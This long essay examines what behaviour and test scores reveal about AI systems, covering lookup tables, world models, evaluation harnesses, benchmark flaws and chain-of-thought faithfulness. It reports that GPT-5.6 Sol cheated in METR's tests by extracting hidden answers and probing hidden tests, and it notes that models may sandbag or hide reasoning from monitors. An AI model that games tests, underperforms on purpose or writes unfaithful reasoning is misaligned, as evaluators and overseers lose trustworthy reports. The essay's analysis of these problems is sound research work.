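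Block replies that this does not affect his argument, because he is attacking a definition, and a definition of intelligence fails if an unintelligent thing could meet it even in principle. His opponents might add that a system must produce its replies without a search that grows unmanageably large. But that condition concerns what happens inside the system, so adding it concedes his point.

I think Block is right about the definition. But most people who watch a machine's behaviour want to know what that machine is probably doing, and for that purpose the size of the table matters a lot.

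### What success on new cases rules out

Scott Aaronson points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the table must grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) used the amount of information that a region of space and time can hold and transmit to calculate how long a purely memorising machine could keep up a conversation. He puts the limit at a few seconds in his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015). Any real machine that converses sensibly for an hour, on whatever subject the judge chooses, must therefore use a more compact method than looking up whole conversations.

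*Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give 13 × 12. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a table with a billion answers would cover about one pair in 80 billion. A program that correctly multiplies a hundred random pairs is almost certainly not using a table like this.

A system that multiplies ten-digit numbers correctly might be using any of several methods. It could multiply digit by digit, as children learn to at school, or add the numbers' logarithms to enough decimal places, convert the sum back and round it, and its answers would be the same. Timing it might distinguish some methods, since adding a ten-digit number to itself billions of times would be noticeably slow, but two fast methods could easily take about the same time.

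*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) remarks that GPT-4 can seem to philosophers like a thought experiment come to life, and compares it with Block's machine. A network with a trillion weights cannot store 10⁴³⁰ conversations, so it cannot be that machine. It could still resemble a hybrid that Block also mentions, which stores a modest number of prepared exchanges and uses tricks for everything else. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA program of the 1960s used such tricks. If somebody typed a sentence containing "father", it might output a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Success on new questions is good evidence against a hybrid only if the questions are unlike the stored ones and too varied for the tricks, but testers often don't know what a model has stored.

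Block also describes a machine that avoids the problem of size. It simulates a person by calculating the path of every particle in their body, using the same equations over and over. He thinks this machine would not be intelligent either, though he admits that this needs some argument. A reader who disagrees can still accept that its process is nothing like ordinary conversation.

### Two networks that draw the same picture

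The small exclusive-or network described earlier has a twin with a different method:

h1 = ReLU(x − y)

h2 = ReLU(y − x)

output = h1 + h2

This network computes the distance between x and y, whereas the original depends on their sum. When each input is 0 or 1, both networks give the same four outputs. Holding h1 at zero reveals the difference.

| x | y | Output of either network | Original with h1 held at 0 | Twin with h1 held at 0 |
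|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

An observer who may try fractions can also tell the networks apart from outside, but one limited to zeros and ones never can.

Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, made this kind of comparison with networks that each produce one image, such as a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so running it over all the points produces the image. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website whose visitors bred images over many generations by picking the ones they liked. The researchers then trained other networks in the ordinary way to reproduce the same images.

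Every hidden neuron in such a network also has a value at each point, so the researchers could draw each neuron's values as a picture. In the bred networks these pictures looked orderly, and changing a single weight could alter one meaningful feature, such as how far the skull's mouth was open. In the trained networks they looked like patchwork, and similar changes distorted the image in ways that matched no feature of a skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation "fractured" because it splits up information that belongs together, and "entangled" because things that ought to vary separately affect each other.

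They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce this disorder in general. But networks that draw a single picture are very different from a language model. People had also, in effect, bred the orderly networks by hand, which hardly anyone does with a large network. The experiment does show that a network can produce a perfect output with either kind of organisation.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), which builds on the hypothesis without testing it, describes such networks as equivalent under observation but not under intervention. Further training is a long series of interventions on the weights, so two networks that behave identically today may learn the next task very differently.

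### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether a network that gives good directions must have learned a map. They turned records of Manhattan taxi rides into lists, each with a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. Then they trained networks of the kind used in language models to predict the next turn from such lists, without access to a map. They trained some networks on shortest routes and others on random walks through the same 4,580 intersections.

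The networks nearly always predicted a legal next turn, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new journeys.

But legal moves are weak evidence. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are seldom full. They therefore added tests that cover longer sequences of moves. One checks whether the network allows the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination. Another checks whether it recognises that some continuations are possible after one route but not after another that leads somewhere else. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with the legal turn that it rated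 lowest.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| Treats two routes to one place alike (best score 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Finds what tells two places apart (best score 1) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid journeys without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid journeys with detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 51% |

For the network trained on shortest routes, a detour at just 1% of turns cut valid journeys to 66%.

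The researchers also drew the map that best fitted 6,400 journeys by the random-walk network. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. As a control, they put random errors into correct journeys at the network's error rate and drew a map from those. This second map looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that occasional slips in using a correct map did not explain the network's errors.

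Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) recorded and edited the activations of the same random-walk network in *World Modeling in Transformers*, and found an accurate map of Manhattan inside. According to them, the network makes errors because it fails to track its position on the map. This happens mostly on long journeys that are still far from their destination, which were very rare in its training. It may then give a turn that is legal at a different intersection. These errors are not random, which may be why the control produced a much better map.

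When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the network's record of its correct position, it reached its destination on 71.9% of journeys with detours, up from 63.1%. Its score for treating two routes to the same place alike rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Both figures are well short of perfect, so the network's poor record of its position, or at least the part of that problem they could repair, does not explain every failure.

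Their reply doesn't hold for the networks trained on shortest routes. The researchers could reliably read off the current position for 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk network, which learned from taxis driving at random, but for only 12.7% in the network trained on shortest routes. The shortest-route network found the best routes despite having the poorest map, though it roughly represented the direction of its destination.

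The outside tests detected part of this difference, as the third row of the table shows. They could not determine why the random-walk network failed, because a network with an inaccurate map can make the same wrong turn as one that has an accurate map but fails to use it correctly.

Vafa and colleagues found the same gap between performance and consistency outside the taxi example, when they gave GPT-4, then a leading model, puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left exactly the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues could be true, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

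### Too little skill or a strange aim

Behaviour alone also cannot establish what a system is trying to do. If an agent always chooses A over B, it may want A and be good at getting what it wants, it may want B and choose wrongly every time, or it may choose A out of habit, regardless of what it wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put this in general terms. Let R be what the agent wants, and let p be its planner, meaning the way it turns wants into actions, mistakes included. Its behaviour π is then

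π = p(R).

An observer sees only π and has to work back to both p and R. Any R at all will fit, because there is always a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway. Even without such planners, every explanation has a mirror image. Let −p be the planner that does for any goal what p would do for the opposite goal. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

A competent agent that wants A makes the same choices in every situation as an agent that wants to avoid A but always picks the action that serves its goal worst. Observing more of their choices therefore cannot tell us which is which.

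Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't work here. The mirror image adds only a couple of minus signs, so it is almost as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations are simpler than the true one. For example, an observer could say that the agent is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what it does, which takes hardly more words than describing the behaviour. A true account of a person would probably take many more, because it would have to list what the person values and how they forget, procrastinate and misjudge risks.

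An odd act therefore has at least two possible explanations. A chess player who gives away her queen may have blundered, or she may be letting a child win. Similarly, Block points out that an intelligent machine might not act intelligently if it believed that doing so was against its interests.

People nevertheless often tell blunders from kindness by making modest assumptions about each other. One is that extra time to think does not make an agent worse at getting what it wants. Suppose an agent picks A in 60% of cases when it has a second to decide and in 95% when it has a minute. If it wanted B, the extra time would be making its choices worse, so the assumption supports the view that it wants A. Similarly, a chess player who loses her queen in one-minute games but keeps it in slow ones probably lacks skill at speed, while a player who loses it more often when she has an hour is probably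 giving it away on purpose.

Another reasonable assumption is that aims stay fairly stable while difficulty varies. If so, errors should be more common on hard problems than on easy ones.

This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour plus simplicity is not enough, because the assumptions about time and difficulty are extra premises that the observer has to get from elsewhere. People get them from long acquaintance with human beings when they judge each other, and from knowing a program's training when they judge something like KataGo. Its makers trained it to win at Go, so people could safely call its worst moves blunders. When a language model is trained on many kinds of text and then on many kinds of reward, its makers know less about what aims they have produced. A model that had a reason to look unskilled could also break the assumptions on purpose.

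## How tests understate and overstate what a system can do

A system may score low on a test because it lacks the ability being tested, or because something about the test keeps it from using an ability it has. A high score can also mislead, because a system may reach the right answers in a way that works only on the test.

### Performance and competence

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the usual terms for this difference. Competence is what a speaker knows about a language, and performance is what the speaker says on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows English grammar.

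Psychologists have since applied the distinction to other abilities. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Jean Piaget observed that babies younger than about nine months do not look for a toy hidden under a cloth, and he concluded that they do not understand that hidden objects still exist. Many later researchers have argued that babies understand this much earlier, but forget to search or cannot coordinate the movements. Mitchell also describes a 2024 study of small language models by Hu and Frank. The probabilities the models gave to sentences showed that they could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but the models did badly when tested on this explicitly.

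The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines need the same care. If a program receives every pixel of an image while a person gets only a glimpse, the difference in their scores may reflect the test conditions more than their abilities.

A system's capability is what it can do under the best possible conditions, so it is closer to competence than to performance. Elicitation is the attempt to provide those conditions through prompts, tools, time and training. A fair success shows that a system has an ability, but a failure may show only that elicitation was poor, as it often is.

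A success is fair if the system did not guess, had not seen the answer and got no hint of the kind that Clever Hans relied on. A system that guesses on four-option questions gets each one right a quarter of the time, but gets ten in a row right only about once in a million attempts. Even a fair success shows only that the system can do the task sometimes.

In 2020, when people were trying out GPT-3, an early large language model, the writer Gwern Branwen wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so each answer is only one of many the model could have given, and a badly written prompt can make good answers rare.

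Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability q on each attempt. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1%, there is a 37% chance that the model fails 100 times in a row. The chance that it fails 1,000 times in a row is about 1 in 23,000, so a thousand failures are good evidence that q is below 1%. But q depends on the prompt, so a thousand failures with one prompt are much weaker evidence about what the model would do with a better prompt.

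### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared the facts that three language models encode internally with the facts they express. For each of about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a product, the researchers collected 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct one if it was missing. They scored every answer in two ways. The external scores used only the probabilities the model gives to words, such as how likely it is to write the answer, or to write "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a probe, a simple program they had trained on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones using the model's activations.

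One study paired correct answers to a question with incorrect ones, and defined the model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability that the model writes it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
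| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 (lowest) | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by how likely the model is to write them, the correct one comes first in three pairs, all involving "Volvo", so the model's knowledge by that measure is 3/8. The probe ranks the correct answer first in all eight pairs, although the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

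Across all the questions, the internal score measured 40% more knowledge on average than the best external score. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced the correct answer once.

This is a limited kind of knowledge. The probe picks from a list, and people can also recognise a name they could not have recalled. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among answers the models had produced, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the missing correct answers, which requires already knowing them. The three models were small, with 7 to 9 billion weights, so the size of the gap may differ in larger ones.

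Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a related gap in much larger models without looking inside them. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered each of four questions correctly. Two asked for the fact in one direction, as in "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", and two in the other, as in "Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

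GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. When the models could work through a question first, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Models struggled more with reverse questions than with forward ones, but did equally well on both when they could choose the answer from a list.

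The definition of knowing is strict, so a model that answers three of the four questions correctly does not count as knowing the fact. The passage may make some answers easier to work out, though the researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess. Even so, a wrong answer from one of these models does not show that the fact is missing from the model. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out facts that seem accessible only through a model's activations.

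### One model with scores of 62.7% and 99.9%

A language model's test results also depend on the harness, the program that connects the model to the test. The harness gives the model each new task or game state, carries out the model's actions, and controls how much of the earlier work the model can still use.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two very different scores for the same model on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. With the Standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the history when it grew too long.

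| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score far more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, and the adapter runs also cost less.

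OpenAI had already found the cause of a similar gap in its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in the official results although it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could see a log of its moves with brief notes, but the harness deleted the oldest entries once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of deleting old entries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

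OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize tested Astra under both conditions and publishes both results. The Standard harness lets people compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The 99.9% is better evidence of Astra's capability on these games, because capability means what a system can do under the best conditions anyone could provide. Comparing one model's score under one condition with another model's score under the other can make progress look larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

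Neither score measures how well Astra would do outside the games. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-like general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### A test that rejected correct answers

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports in public Python projects. A model reads the report and the code and writes a fix, which must pass a set of hidden tests.

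By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know why it was rising so slowly. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

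Some tests were too narrow. In one bug report, the fault was that a program for drawing diagrams of code ignored certain information about types. The programmer who originally fixed it had written a new function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests required a function with that name. The name wasn't in the report, so a model could fix the fault correctly and still fail. Other tests were too broad. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests checked all three fixes, but the description given to the models covered only one.

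About 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) are flawed. A model that fixed every fault correctly but could not guess the hidden requirements might therefore score no more than about 84%. The missing points would mostly reflect flaws in the test rather than limits in the model's ability.

The same audit found that the test could also overstate what models can do. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called edit_only, which the description did not specify. In its written working, the model mentioned that this setting had appeared in a later version of the software, so it had evidently seen the project's later history in training. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question other models about the problems, and every model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's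 identification number.

The flawed tests lowered an 80.9% score on this benchmark while material the models remembered raised it, and readers could not tell from the score how large either error was.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data include the test problems or their answers. They can sometimes detect it from the dates of the problems. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how GPT-4, released in 2023, did extremely well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. This pattern would be expected if the model had seen the earlier problems in training.

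A system can also use a shortcut, a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the test but has no connection to it otherwise. In 2018, researchers reported on a network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors had often placed rulers beside the malignant ones. New photographs from the same clinics would probably have had rulers beside malignant lesions too, so testing the network on them would not have exposed the shortcut.

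Mitchell and her colleagues looked for shortcuts in how models solve ConceptARC, a set of simple puzzles about finding the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They asked three reasoning models for both the rule and the finished grid. When the models' grids were correct, the stated rule was the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. One model reached a correct grid by chance from a rule that didn't fit the examples. The models received the colours as numbers, and some of their rules used the size of those numbers, which has no meaning in the puzzle.

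The grids in the same experiment also understated what the models could do. When the models received the puzzles as images, they sometimes stated the right rule but got the grid wrong because they had misjudged its dimensions. Marking only the grids would have given the models too little credit in the image version and too much in the other.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A system can also get a high score by breaking the rules of the test, and testers then have to decide how to count the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026.

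METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). This length is the time a person would need, not how long the model can keep working (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

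METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test or uses forbidden methods instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. On another, it designed its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
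|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model solves four of ten long tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (four out of seven) if testers discard the cheating attempts. METR's three estimates lie much further apart than these rates. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it also had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. This made its 71-hour estimate highly uncertain, with an upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

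METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how much a user could get done with the model's honest work. But this may understate capability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for programming it didn't do, although finding a hidden answer also takes some skill.

METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had the right to approve the published evaluation, but METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

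A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, or even underperform on purpose, so its score can be misleading even when the tasks and marking are sound.

### Strange intelligence

People can often judge each other's abilities well from small samples. For example, an accountant who cannot add two short numbers probably cannot handle a complicated tax return. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that such inferences depend on a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, so they are unsafe for AI systems.

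They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Because there are many goals and environments, and no single correct way to weigh them, they reject the idea that all minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They call an intelligence familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, and strange to the extent that it does not. A strange intelligence may have insights that no person has had and also make errors that hardly any person would make, sometimes in the same field.

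The philosophers compare these errors with optical illusions. Most people see two equal lines as different in length when the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. A being without this weakness might find the mistake ridiculous, but it would be wrong to conclude that people cannot reason. Similarly, an image classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle has a blind spot, but that alone does not show how well it would classify other pictures.

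The argument depends on how closely different abilities go together. Suppose half of all applicants for an accounting job, human or AI, are competent, and the test is a simple sum. Among people, 1% of competent applicants and 40% of incompetent ones get the sum wrong. The chance that a person who gets it wrong is competent is then 1/41, or about 2%. Among AI systems, suppose the figures are 10% and 12%. The chance that a system that gets it wrong is competent is then 10/22, or about 45%. The same absurd error is therefore much weaker evidence of incompetence in an AI system than in a person.

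One absurd error is therefore weak evidence about how a system will do on very different tasks, though it is better evidence about similar ones. The Yale Review describes a 2025 study in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is still 190, yet every model they tested did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals. This was good evidence about those models' arithmetic, because a person who has mastered such problems can ignore irrelevant details. Newer models may do better.

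Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same caution to successes. They deny that language models have a broad range of human-like abilities just because, as they mention, the models score above the human average on IQ tests. IQ tests may predict other abilities in people, but nobody can assume they do so in a system with a different pattern of skills.

How strange today's AI systems are is partly an empirical question, and the philosophers offer no measurements. The systems' abilities must be related to some extent, or METR would have had no reason to consult other test scores when its own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol proved unreliable. But researchers have to find out which abilities go together in AI systems, because they cannot assume the pattern is the same as in people.

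### When a good record is enough

Some people think it is unnecessary to examine what lies behind a result. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and people trust a colleague's work without examining her brain. They argue that people can likewise rely on a system that gets good results.

A system's test record can often show how reliable it is, even if people don't know how it works or haven't decided whether it is intelligent. Suppose a system has handled n cases without a failure, and its future cases will be of the same kinds in the same proportions. If its failure rate were p, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 cases without a failure, people can therefore be fairly confident that it will fail in no more than about one case in a thousand.

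A program's track record matters less if people can easily check each result, as they can check the factors of a number by multiplying them. The program can then be useful even if it is usually wrong.

The comparison with drugs only partly supports this view. Regulators require trials on patients who resemble those who will take the drug, and the way human bodies work changes little from year to year. A good record can be worthless for patients who differ from those already treated. Thalidomide seemed a safe sedative in the 1950s but caused severe defects in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy.

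AI systems often face new kinds of cases. Companies replace models within months, and the old model's record does not carry over to the new one. Users think of tasks that nobody tested, and some deliberately look for weaknesses. Such a search produced an opponent that beat the Go program KataGo, even though amateurs could beat that opponent. Even a failure rate of one in a thousand may be too high if a failure could kill someone, or if the system makes a million decisions a day.

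The comparison with colleagues has a different weakness. People who trust a colleague with a new task rely on her record and on their long experience of other people. They have learned, for example, that someone who writes careful reports can probably add up a column of figures. That experience is much less help in judging a strange intelligence. A colleague's blind spot also affects mainly her own work, whereas a model's fault may affect thousands of offices that use it.

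Knowing something about how a system works can show where its past results stop predicting its performance. The skin-lesion network had an excellent record on its original photographs, and testing it on more photographs of the same kind would only have strengthened that record. But a doctor who knew that the network responded to rulers could have predicted that it would do worse in a clinic that never used them.

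## What a model's written reasoning shows

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer an easy way to find out how they work. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Asked when a train that leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes will arrive, a model may write that 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, that an hour after 14:50 is 15:50, and that the train therefore arrives at 16:25. Anyone can check these steps without having to interpret the model's activations.

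A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, is also an output. The same weights produce both, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the computation behind each token is equally opaque. The model takes the reasoning as input when it produces the answer, so the reasoning can be part of the computation, as written notes are when a person does long division. It can also be a plausible story that has little to do with how the model got its answer.

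### Legible text and faithful text

A chain of thought shows how a model reached an answer only if it is legible, meaning a competent reader can follow it, and faithful, meaning it describes the computation that produced the answer. It can have either property without the other.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models often switched to (A) on the new question and wrote fluent arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes such arguments as rationalisations of answers that come from superficial cues. They are legible but unfaithful, meaning that they don't describe how the model reached its answer. The same is true of a model's explanation when it adds two numbers by one method and describes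 another.

For the opposite case, suppose a model writes "qv 7, lim 3, qv lim 21" and answers that a room measuring 7 metres by 3 has an area of 21 square metres. A reader who doesn't know this shorthand can't follow it. An experimenter could change the 7 in the model's reasoning to an 8, delete everything after "lim 3" and let the model continue. If the answer becomes 24, the model was using the written reasoning to calculate the area.

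Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by altering it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one team that cut chains of thought short, added mistakes to them and reworded them to see whether the answers changed. Models often reach the right answer anyway, which suggests that they did not need the text, although a model may also have corrected the mistake without writing down the correction.

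A legible and faithful text may still be incomplete, so *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures "coverage" as well as legibility. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. Legibility also depends on the reader, which may be another model. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, point out that developers increasingly give one model's chain of thought to another, either to monitor the first model or to train a smaller one.

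Readers also have trouble telling which steps mattered. If a model gets the right answer 40% of the time when it continues from a certain point, and 70% of the time once it has written one more sentence, that sentence is worth 30 percentage points. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used this kind of repeated sampling to measure the value of reasoning steps and found that a step's wording only partly reveals its value.

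### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Many experiments on faithfulness plant a hint in the question so that the experimenters know one thing that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When the hint moved the model to the suggested option, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

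Given these figures, a mention of a hint is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose a model uses a hint in half of all cases and mentions it in 25% of those, and also mentions it in 1% of the cases where it made no difference. A mention then raises the probability that the model used the hint from 50% to about 96%, while the absence of a mention lowers it only to about 43%.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. According to *Lie to Me*, Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1 and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A single percentage therefore can't describe how faithful a model's written reasoning is.

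Unfaithful reasoning also appears when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in ordinary test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to opposite questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

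### When the text has to carry the reasoning

A model can adopt a hinted answer without writing about it, because adopting the answer takes very little computation. Other tasks need many steps, each depending on the one before, like a treasure hunt in which each clue gives the location of the next. Extra helpers don't speed up such a hunt, but they could quickly find the largest of a thousand numbers by comparing them in pairs.

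Most current language models are transformers, which are good at the second kind of task. For each new token, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but in an ordinary transformer, only the token the model has just written passes from the top of the stack back to the bottom. According to *Opaque serial depth*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind calls these models wide but shallow. If a task needs more successive steps than the stack allows, some of the model's reasoning has to pass through the text it writes.

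Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest run of dependent steps that a model can do without passing through readable text. They calculate it as follows:

1. Break the network's arithmetic into simple steps, each of which combines two numbers or transforms one.
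2. Mark the points that people can read, which are normally the tokens.
3. Find the longest chain of steps between one readable point and the next.

Adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. In the small exclusive-or network, the longest chain has five steps: add x and y, subtract 1, apply ReLU, multiply by −2, and add h1. But the output depends only on the sum of x and y, so adding them and applying one function to the total gives the same result in two steps. The definition uses the shortest method of reasonable size, which excludes giant lookup tables like Block's. Finding the shortest method for a large network is probably impractical, so the published figures are upper limits.

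For Google's Gemma 3 models, the limits range from 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-weight model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-weight model. The smallest model's limit is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens, so doubling the text adds only eight steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also tried a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Their automatic calculator found a depth of 4,096 for this design, compared with 11,268 for the Gemma model that uses a similar number of weights per token. Much of the difference must be due to the number of layers, which was 28 in the mixture-of-experts model and 48 in the Gemma model.

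Other designs let a model do more computation that doesn't appear in its written reasoning. In this table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the number of activations that represent a token, and C the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | Where information can travel without becoming text | Depth grows roughly with |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Up through the layers | L × (log T + log D) |
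| Recurrent network | Up through the layers and along from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Reasoning in activations | From the top layer back to the bottom, at every step | C × L × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory kept between queries | From one query to any later one | No fixed limit |

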